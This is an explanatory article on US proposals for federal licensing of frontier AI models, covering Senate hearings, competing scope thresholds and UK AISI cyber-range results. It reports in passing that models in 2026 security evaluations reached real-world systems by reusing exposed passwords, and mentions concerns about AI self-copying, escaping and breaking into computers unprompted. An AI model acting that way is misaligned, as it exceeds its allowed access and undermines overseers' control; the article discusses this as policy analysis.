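# Proposals for a US federal licensing agency for frontier AI models

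## What a license for an AI model means, and who proposed one

In 2023 and 2024, two technology companies and two bipartisan groups of US senators proposed requiring developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to get permission from the federal government. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 its chief executive asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing rule that would apply to OpenAI too. None of the four proposals had become law by December 2026.

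People in this debate sometimes used "license" to mean a strict permit and sometimes to mean little more than filing a form.

### Models, weights and permission

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In spring 2023 the usual example was GPT-4, the most advanced model OpenAI then offered. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2023), described such models as large statistical prediction machines. Given a request, the model predicts a likely next word, then the word after that, as a phone's autocomplete does on a far smaller scale. Developers set up a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, feed it enormous amounts of text, and let the training process change the numbers until the predictions improve, rather than writing the prediction rules by hand. The final numbers are the model's weights.

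A model's weights matter to a regulator because anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Altman told the senators that OpenAI did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models beyond itself and Microsoft. Customers used the models over the internet, which let OpenAI watch for misuse and act on it. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A government can order a company to shut down an online service, but it has no practical way to recall weights that thousands of people have already saved. A rule that takes effect before release can therefore prevent weights from spreading, which a later penalty cannot undo.

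A license is government permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, and the government can refuse or withdraw it. An AI license might cover training a model, releasing it or hosting it. Registration is much less demanding, because a developer only has to tell the government about a model and can carry on without waiting for approval.

Prior approval means that a developer may not release a model until the government approves it, much as a homeowner may need a building permit before starting an extension. If the government instead has a power to block, the developer may release the model unless the government forbids it. Large company mergers in the United States work roughly this way. The companies notify the antitrust authorities and wait a fixed period, and if the authorities do nothing, the deal can close. The difference matters when officials are slow, short of staff or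 undecided, because their inaction keeps a model off the market only under prior approval.

Licensing often involves prior approval of each product, but it doesn't have to, because a license may apply to a company instead. A licensed driver, for example, can drive any ordinary car without asking for permission again. If AI licenses worked that way, a company could hold one for years and release several models under it, whereas licenses for individual models would require approval for every release.

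### Four proposals, none of them a bill

Sam Altman of OpenAI made the first proposal on May 16, 2023, in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, followed on May 25 with a white paper, "Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future".

The third proposal came from the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. They released their "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act" in the week before a hearing on September 12, 2023, according to Crowell's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's note to clients. Despite its name, the framework contained no statutory text. It is a short outline from Senator Blumenthal's office, with a few sentences of aims under each of five headings. Licensing comes first, and the outline also covers subjects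 such as lawsuits and export controls.

The senators did not use the terms "license" and "register" consistently. Under a heading about a "licensing regime", they wrote that companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, should have to "register with an independent oversight body". Taken alone, that describes registration, but they also made licensing conditional on developers maintaining certain safety programs and wanted the body to audit companies "seeking licenses". They evidently meant a license that the body could refuse. They left open whether a company would need one license or a new one for each model.

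The fourth proposal came in April 2024 from Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine). They presented their "Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks" in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. The framework was much narrower than the Blumenthal–Hawley outline. Reed's office said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that the four senators were concerned only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They also used "frontier" in an unusual sense, for advanced models "still yet to be developed", which would have excluded every model on sale in April 2024.

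The Romney framework was not enacted, although one archive copy is labeled "enacted". Romney hoped the proposal would serve as "a starting point for discussion", and the senators invited public comments until May 17. The framework led to a bill later in 2024, but Congress did not pass it.

### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Senator Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a recording that sounded like him. ChatGPT had written the words, and voice-cloning software had produced the audio from his old floor speeches. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), senators of both parties repeatedly regretted that Congress had acted too late on social media. They did not want to repeat the mistake, which made them unusually receptive to the idea of a regulator.

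Altman asked for three slightly different things that day. In the written statement, the request was for the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. A government could have followed that advice to the letter and never gained the power to refuse a model. The statement also contained no call for a new federal agency. Altman suggested instead that a broad range of experts and organizations should write the safety standards and keep them up to date. (OpenAI's website dates the statement June 22, 2023, five weeks after the hearing for which Altman wrote it.)

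In Altman's spoken opening statement, the phrase became "licensing and testing requirements". The written version had also included testing, as one of the duties that a license or registration would enforce, so the real change was that he left out registration. He gave a third version when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three rules they would impose if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman's first was to "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could also revoke licenses. His second was a set of safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and his third was audits by independent experts.

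This drift may not mean much, since people speak less carefully than they write. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had also suggested the agency to Altman before Kennedy asked his question. Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked whether AI tools should need licenses as well, and Altman said yes. Graham then proposed an agency that "issues them a license and can take it away", so that a careless company could lose its business, and Altman agreed. Judging by the prepared testimony, the licensing agency looks more like a senator's idea that OpenAI welcomed than a plan that OpenAI brought to Washington.

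Altman also limited his proposal to more advanced AI. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, and noted that a rule requiring labels on AI-generated images would not need licensing. Altman agreed, and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

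Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, instead argued for what the company calls precision regulation, in which the law governs particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Congress would define the highest-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and for high-risk uses they would have to assess the system's effects, including bias, before relying on it. The model itself would not need a license, but a hiring tool built on it might face heavy duties while a joke generator built on it faced almost none.

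Graham pressed IBM's Montgomery on whether the country needed an agency, and Montgomery said "I don't think so", arguing that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that Congress should not delay action on present harms. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono saw a more basic difficulty with rules about uses, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and a rule would have to distinguish the two after the tool is already widely available. But when asked whether AI tools should need a license, Montgomery said "some of them, potentially, yes", and later agreed with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that one could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

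Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, went furthest toward prior approval. He based his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines before companies may sell them. A developer would have to make a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders would judge it. Afterward, an agency would monitor the product, with authority to "call things back". Marcus tied the review to the number of people exposed. Research could continue, as could releases to a million or even ten million users, but a company should not release a product to 100 million people without an outside check. Altman's threshold depended on what a model can do, so the two schemes could easily have covered different products.

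Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". When he asked which existing agency could meet the challenge, Marcus named a few that could help in part but said the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organization. Durbin hoped Congress would create "a great U.S. agency" but worried that it would have no control over AI developed abroad.

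Hawley was skeptical of a licensing agency, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the pattern for a century. Hawley proposed something simpler, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Congress would create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the developer. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, for instance on misinformation produced in bulk. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is powerful long before any verdict.

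Four months later Hawley backed a framework whose first proposal was a licensing body. The text reflects some of the earlier doubts. It includes conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, which the senators justified as a defense against regulatory capture, and it preserves the right to sue alongside licensing.

### The July and September hearings

Blumenthal ended the May hearing by warning that companies would "run circles around" any agency without money and scientific expertise. By the next hearing, on July 25, he had concluded that "we need some kind of regulatory agency", and he counted licensing for high-risk AI development among the ideas with growing support in both parties.

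All three witnesses at the July hearing wanted binding rules, but only two asked for licenses in their opening statements. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) volume for July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked that new models be required to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, with outside testers and government security experts involved. This comes close to prior approval, because a developer would need somebody's permission to release a model, whatever the law called it. Amodei also said that the science of testing was in its infancy and that developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely. A licensing office would face the same problem, since wide release is what creates the risk.

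Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, called for licensing "people and organizations", which is more like a driver's license than a building permit. Licensees would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, and would have to allow independent audits. Bengio also pointed out that while training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, someone who downloads a model's open weights can cheaply adapt them for new purposes, such as election trolling. He said he had no full solution, but suggested that governments could at least stop further releases of large pretrained models, since very few companies could make them.

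Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing, a national agency, third-party testing, and an international coordinating body. He also wanted to require developers to recall from the market any system that breaks the rules.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was already circulating by the September 12 hearing, which gave Microsoft a chance to endorse it. Brad Smith, the company's president, backed licenses for both advanced models and high-risk uses, with an independent agency in charge. "You can't drive a car until you get a license", Smith told the subcommittee, according to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). The comparison is inexact, because a driver's license covers a person and Smith went on to describe a requirement that each model or application would have to meet. He called licensing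 indispensable in some high-risk cases but not sufficient for everything, and did not want to move drug approvals from the FDA to an AI agency. Smith also wanted the government to license cloud infrastructure providers, the companies whose data centers run the models, according to the law firm Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023).

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, also spoke of licensing, but he meant something closer to IBM's plan. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need "enhanced licensing and certification" under the laws that already govern those sectors. Frontier models themselves worried him less. He called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction" and said that no country controlled a chokepoint through which all AI development had to pass. If he was right about the chokepoint, a US license would bind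 US companies but not foreign developers.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought that much of the discussion was too timid. Hartzog considered audits, assessments and certifications necessary, but said companies tend to turn them into box-checking that leaves their business models intact. Hartzog wanted to ban some practices, such as emotion recognition, and wanted lawmakers to ask whether certain systems should exist before setting guardrails for them. Hartzog praised the framework for using many tools at once and was not arguing against licensing in particular, but the criticism applies to any license that a company could earn with paperwork alone.

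Later in the hearing, Hawley demanded to know why parents should trust Microsoft's chatbot with 13-year-olds. Smith replied that Microsoft was not asking for trust, and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. When Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed, Smith replied that Hawley's own framework proposed one. Blumenthal hoped to turn that framework into legislation by the end of 2023. Kennedy doubted that the Senate was close to ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and expected small steps instead.

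## Cyber risk as a reason for licensing

In the debate over licensing, "cyber" covers two separate concerns. Cyber misuse risk is the risk that a model helps someone break into, disrupt or damage computer systems. For example, a criminal might ask a model to write malware or tell it to break into a company's network. Model security means protecting the model itself, especially its weights, from theft or leaks, so the target of an attack is the AI developer.

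Misuse and theft call for different rules. A government worried about misuse would assess what a model can do and how reliably it refuses dangerous requests, and might forbid its release. A government worried about theft would inspect the security of the developer's servers, staff and buildings, and would need to start early because a thief can copy the model's weights as soon as they exist. The risk of theft would not justify keeping a well-guarded model off the market.

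Worries about model theft and misuse overlap, though, because someone running stolen weights on their own computers escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

### What each proposal said about cyber

Most of the cybersecurity section in Altman's written testimony is about model security. Altman told the senators that OpenAI paid outsiders to try to break into its systems, had controls against theft by insiders, and had recently begun offering cash rewards to people who reported flaws. In one paragraph on misuse, he acknowledged that people can use AI tools both to carry out cyberattacks and to defend against them. He said OpenAI was setting up grants for defensive research and had given outside security researchers early access to GPT-4 to test its cybersecurity abilities.

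Altman's request for licensing or registration comes later, in a section about working with governments, and he did not connect it to cyberattacks. His proposed capability threshold could have included hacking, but he did not say which capabilities he meant.

In its white paper *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid, the water system and city traffic. Operators would have to build in the brakes, test them regularly, and run these systems in licensed data centers that could apply the brakes as a second layer of protection. Microsoft presented this mainly as an answer to people who doubt that humans can control AI as it grows more powerful, and compared the brakes to those on elevators and high-speed trains. The brakes might also help if a hacker took over the system that runs a power grid. The paper's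 foreword mentioned that AI was already helping to fend off cyberattacks.

The word "cyber" does not appear in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Its national security item, in the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, calls for export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. This is closer to model security than to misuse, since the aim is to keep adversaries from obtaining the models. But export controls govern sales and other transfers, and would not stop someone from stealing a model.

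Only the Romney framework made cyber misuse an explicit ground for refusing a license. AGORA's archived full text, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), lists cyber threats as one of four extreme risks. The framework would have covered models trained with enough computing power if they were general-purpose or "intended to be used for" cybersecurity or three other sensitive fields. A very large model built only to find software flaws would therefore have needed a license, even if its maker sold it only to defenders.

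The four senators dealt with model security separately. Developers would have had to follow cybersecurity standards to prevent models from being leaked or stolen, but this requirement belonged to the development stage, before licensing. The evaluation for a license would "only consider" whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. Read literally, this wording means that a developer with careless security could have passed the evaluation despite violating the cybersecurity requirement.

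The senators gave their reasons in a letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). They wrote that powerful models could help "bad actors" create customized malware or automate attacks at greater scale and speed. The intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security expected attacks to become larger, faster and harder to detect. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, warned that attackers would not need long to develop more powerful and scalable tools. The senators also conceded that AI may help cyber defenders.

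The letter offers less evidence on cyber risk than on biological risk. The senators cited research on biological weapons from Carnegie Mellon, the RAND Corporation and several other groups, but their cyber case for a license rested mostly on officials' predictions. This was reasonable in April 2024, when there was little else to cite.

### What senators heard in 2023

At the May 2023 hearing, the senators focused much of their attention on dangers other than cyberattacks. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" was the loss of jobs, and Hawley began by asking whether models that predict public opinion could be used to manipulate voters. Marcus came closer to cyber risk when he described Auto-GPT, which he thought could have "drastic and difficult-to-predict security consequences". Outside developers had built the program soon after the release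 of GPT-4, and it could access the internet directly and write source code. However, Marcus's example was criminals creating "counterfeit people", which is closer to fraud than to hacking.

Anthropic's Amodei concentrated on biological weapons in July. His concern about computer security was that a foreign state or criminal group might steal a model that a company had spent many millions of dollars training. He wanted the government to secure the whole AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers.

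Russell raised a different possibility at that hearing, that an AI system might break into other computers without anyone asking it to. He wanted a mandatory kill switch for any system that did so or copied itself. Blumenthal imagined a superhuman AI deciding by itself to contaminate Washington's water supply through the utility's systems. Neither case involves a human attacker to deter or prosecute, and checking customers' identities would not help.

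In their April 2024 letter, the four senators behind the Romney framework cited a separate hearing from September 2023, "Advanced Technology: Examining Threats to National Security", held by the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on emerging threats and spending oversight. According to the letter, published by the Office of Senator Angus King, senators heard that advanced models could assist in developing extreme threats and that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to risks from general-purpose frontier models. The testimony about authority matters more for licensing, because if existing agencies already had the power to act, Congress would not need a new permit, however dangerous the models were.

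The letter also quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, a federal research center, who appeared before the Senate energy committee that month. Stevens warned that in the future a few people with strong enough AI tools might secretly create "a novel chemical, biological, or cyber threat".

### From beginner exercises to a hardened network

The case for licensing on grounds of cyber misuse needs three things to be true:

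- Frontier models will give serious help to attackers.
- Testing can detect this before release.
- Holding back the release reduces harm.

By late 2026, the evidence on all three was much better than what the senators had, and the most detailed came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization.

AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, first by questioning chatbots and later through capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. That was when the four senators released their framework. No model completed an expert-level task until April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded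 on 73% of expert-level tasks.

These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to string many steps together. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first looking around to taking full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

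The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, because the network was small and weakly defended, nobody was watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

A partial answer came within eight months. AISI's new simulation, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This time the designers did not plant a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that Britain's cyber defense agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), helped review the design. The network has three separate groups of Windows accounts and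 machines, for corporate work, management and research. Its defenses include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators, and software that looks for malicious activity on individual computers.

Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the network's Windows systems. It had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research group, which would give it control of the group's Windows machines. AISI told the models the goal but nothing about how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and wrote or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulations.

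OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The time given in the title of Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) is about a third of that model's median and presumably refers to its fastest run.

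The conditions favored the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team, human or AI, was responding to the intrusion, and one set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. A mistake in the router settings let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside.

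In other respects, the test may understate the danger. AISI thought a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which was the subject of the senators' letter. Still, an attacker who can have a model carry out a successful intrusion for $168 needs much less skill than before.

Tests on real products show the same trend, with lower scores. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Astra's success rate on medium challenges was 30%, lower than on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

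Actual attacks have changed more slowly than test scores. On September 22, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. Two months later, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using hacking software designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. They had gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

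The 2024 warnings have held up fairly well on this evidence. Homeland Security predicted faster and larger attacks, and the summary of NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) contains nearly the same forecast, that AI will raise hostile actors' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals. It is now hard to deny that frontier models can give attackers serious help. It is much less clear how much of the harm so far came from frontier models, since the NCSC's account mentions cheap open ones.

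### Can a test find the danger before release?

AISI's work suggests that a licensing office could feasibly test models. The institute ran its experiments in closed simulations, so an office could test a model the same way before any customer had used it. In Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. A licensing office would have had little trouble seeing which models deserved attention. However, AISI published the results after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so they do not show whether an office could finish testing in time to decide on a release.

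A model's failure on a cyber test gives the office much less information than a success. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office computers. A later version of the model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten tries and The Last Ones in six, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. An office that had approved the model because of the April result would soon have been wrong about what it could do.

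A model's performance also depends on how many tokens (the small pieces of text it reads and writes) it can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with a higher one. A licensing office would have to set some limit in its tests, but a foreign intelligence service could exceed it.

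Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI predicted in April that simulations without defenses would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. It then made Zero Energy much harder and expected it to challenge models "for a lot longer" than it did, as Shanklin reported. Two models now solve Zero Energy every time, so it can rank them only by speed and cost. If Congress had written a particular test into law in spring 2026, the test would have needed replacing by winter. An agency could update its tests more easily if it had staff who could build new ones.

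It also matters whether testers leave the safeguards on, because tests without them measure what the weights can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from the product. In *path to astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it judged higher risk. The higher refusal rate is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through, and an attacker whose first request fails can try another.

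Under the Romney framework, officials would have judged a model's safeguards. That seems right for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but for an open-weight model, test results with the safeguards off are the better guide to the risk, because people who download the weights can remove the refusals.

Testing can itself be risky. Martin reported that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. They got in mostly by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A licensing law that required dangerous-capability tests of every frontier model would increase the number of these tests, and the government would have to set rules for containing them. Even AISI, with expert help, misconfigured a router in its most carefully designed network.

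### The same skill repairs the flaw

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that holding back a model's release reduces harm, because attackers and defenders need the same skill to find flaws in a program, whether they plan to exploit them or patch them. This dual-use problem is more awkward in computer security than in biology because defenders need offensive skill in their daily work. Companies pay people to break into their systems so that they can fix the flaws those people find.

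AI already does much of this defensive work. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, was to say that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received patches for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, but also warned that attackers could now discover and exploit flaws that organizations had tolerated for far too long. If a licensing office had kept the models from everyone, many of the flaws patched in the kernel would still be open.

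For this reason, some analysts want defenders to have as much access as possible. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged companies and government to patch the key flaws that frontier models reveal, then deploy AI defenses that watch constantly for new ones. It called on every business that uses software to strengthen its defenses within months. On this view, slow licensing could make computers less safe.

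Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that attackers have the advantage because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. A hospital, for example, has to check that its patient-record system still works after an AI agent changes it, while a criminal can use an agent with little concern for what it breaks. A patch also protects only those who install it. If Chismon is right, releasing a model to everyone on the same day helps attackers first, and a delay could be worthwhile if defenders used the time well.

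A license could limit a model to certain users. The Romney framework allowed for different levels of release, and the government could have licensed a riskier model only for vetted customers. Security companies and the maintainers of important software could then have had a few months' head start. This seems the best reply to the dual-use objection, though officials would have to decide who counts as a defender, and a small firm or a volunteer programmer might wait a long time for access.

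Such a head start would last until other developers, including those that release open weights, caught up. In AISI's internal cyber evaluations, open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and the gap later narrowed. A US license could do little about the cheap open models that criminals were already using by November 2026.

Britain's NCSC responded to the December results by telling organizations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The agency warned in the summary of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Its advice makes sense whether or not frontier models are licensed, since some capable models are already in circulation.

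Keeping a model off the market also doesn't protect it from theft. If officials blocked the release of a model with strong hacking abilities, its weights would still be on the developer's servers, and they would be worth more to a foreign intelligence service because nobody could buy access. Licensing can therefore prevent misuse only if models are secure, and the Romney framework was right to require protection against theft from the development stage onward.

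## Which models would have needed a license

The four proposals differed in how they identified the models that would need a license. Altman wanted to go by what a model can do, while Microsoft wanted to start with the amount of computing used to train it. Blumenthal and Hawley named GPT-4 as an example and added models for high-risk uses. The Romney framework was the only one to set a numerical threshold.

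### Four ways to draw the line

At the May 2023 hearing, Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told Altman that any law would need a section defining its scope and asked him to "take a stab at it". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman replied that the easiest rule would be a threshold for the computing power that goes into a model, though it might have to move up or down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and the ability to help create new biological agents, but he did not mention hacking.

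The first example shows why the list would be hard to write. Chatbots could already influence people's beliefs in 2023, but Altman had said that licensing was not meant for existing models. Five weeks later, in *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". That threshold would rise whenever a more capable model was shown to be safe, but someone would have to decide what counted as proof. He listed the definition of covered models among the "many open questions".

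The same answers describe how OpenAI chose which of its own models to examine most closely. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to have much greater or more novel capabilities than earlier ones, which OpenAI often expected because it had used far more computing power to train them.

In a white paper, Microsoft recommended starting with a threshold based on training compute and replacing it "in short order" with one based on capabilities that matter for safety and security, or that represent breakthroughs nobody yet understands. It called compute a "tractable proxy" for capability but expected it to become less reliable as better algorithms got more out of each operation. Microsoft did not suggest a number for the compute threshold.

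A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, but can measure its abilities only after at least part of the training is done. The white paper did not discuss this drawback of a capability threshold. Microsoft wanted licenses to cover development as well as release, and wanted developers to give advance notice of large training runs, so its proposal would have permanently needed some kind of compute rule.

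The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have required licenses for "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and for models used in "high-risk situations", but Senator Blumenthal's office defined neither phrase. The second category would have brought in many more companies, because a facial recognition model can be tiny compared with GPT-4. Read literally, it could also have required a developer to get a license because of how a customer used its model.

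In the text that AGORA archived, the Romney framework covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and wanted the government to reconsider it regularly.

### Counting the operations

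An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication or one addition. A common approximation for the number of operations needed to train a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. For every token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Doubling either the number of parameters or the amount of text therefore doubles the compute.

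Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. Four invented models illustrate the range:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Very large | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Very large, but mostly idle | 50 billion of 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |
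| Small | 30 billion | 5 trillion | 9 × 10^23 | No |

The "large" model closely resembles a real one, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, based on the model's size and the amount of training data. The Romney framework would not have required a license for it, even though anyone can download its weights.

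The Romney framework would also have left out GPT-4, which Blumenthal and Hawley gave as their example of a model to license. Epoch estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the framework's threshold. It based the estimate on the hardware and the length of the training run and rates it as low-precision, but the true figure would have to be almost five times as high for GPT-4 to qualify.

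### How the 2024 bill defined a covered model

Romney, Reed, Moran and King turned their framework into a bill in December 2024, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) kept the 10^26 threshold and still required a model to be either general-purpose or specialized. A specialized model now had to be "designed to produce outputs relating to" biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The bill also added a third condition, that the model be "accessible to users in the United States".

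This condition would have covered a foreign model that Americans could use over the internet, and left out an American model sold only abroad. The bill gave developers duties during training, and its definition of a developer included anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered model. But at that stage the model has not yet used 10^26 operations and no outside user has access to it, so it does not yet meet the conditions for a covered model. A court would probably have read the definition as including models that were going to meet the conditions, since the duties would otherwise make little sense. The drafters could have avoided the problem by writing "intended to be accessible".

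The government could prohibit a model only when a developer wanted to "deploy" it, which meant to release it, sell it or otherwise provide access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Publishing the weights counted as deployment, but using the model inside the company did not. A developer could therefore have trained a model far above the threshold and used it for its own research, programming or security work for years without submitting it for review. This gap matters because an unreviewed model could still be stolen or, as Russell worries, break into other computers unprompted.

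The definition of "deploy" may also have been too broad. It had no exception for testing, so giving independent researchers early access to look for dangers might have counted as deployment. OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft in 2023, under which both companies held the weights, might have counted too, because Microsoft's copy was outside OpenAI's custody.

Separately, the bill required owners of a "covered data center" to report its location and the owner's name. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second at one site. At that peak, a data center would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the peak, 10^26 operations would take about 29 days.

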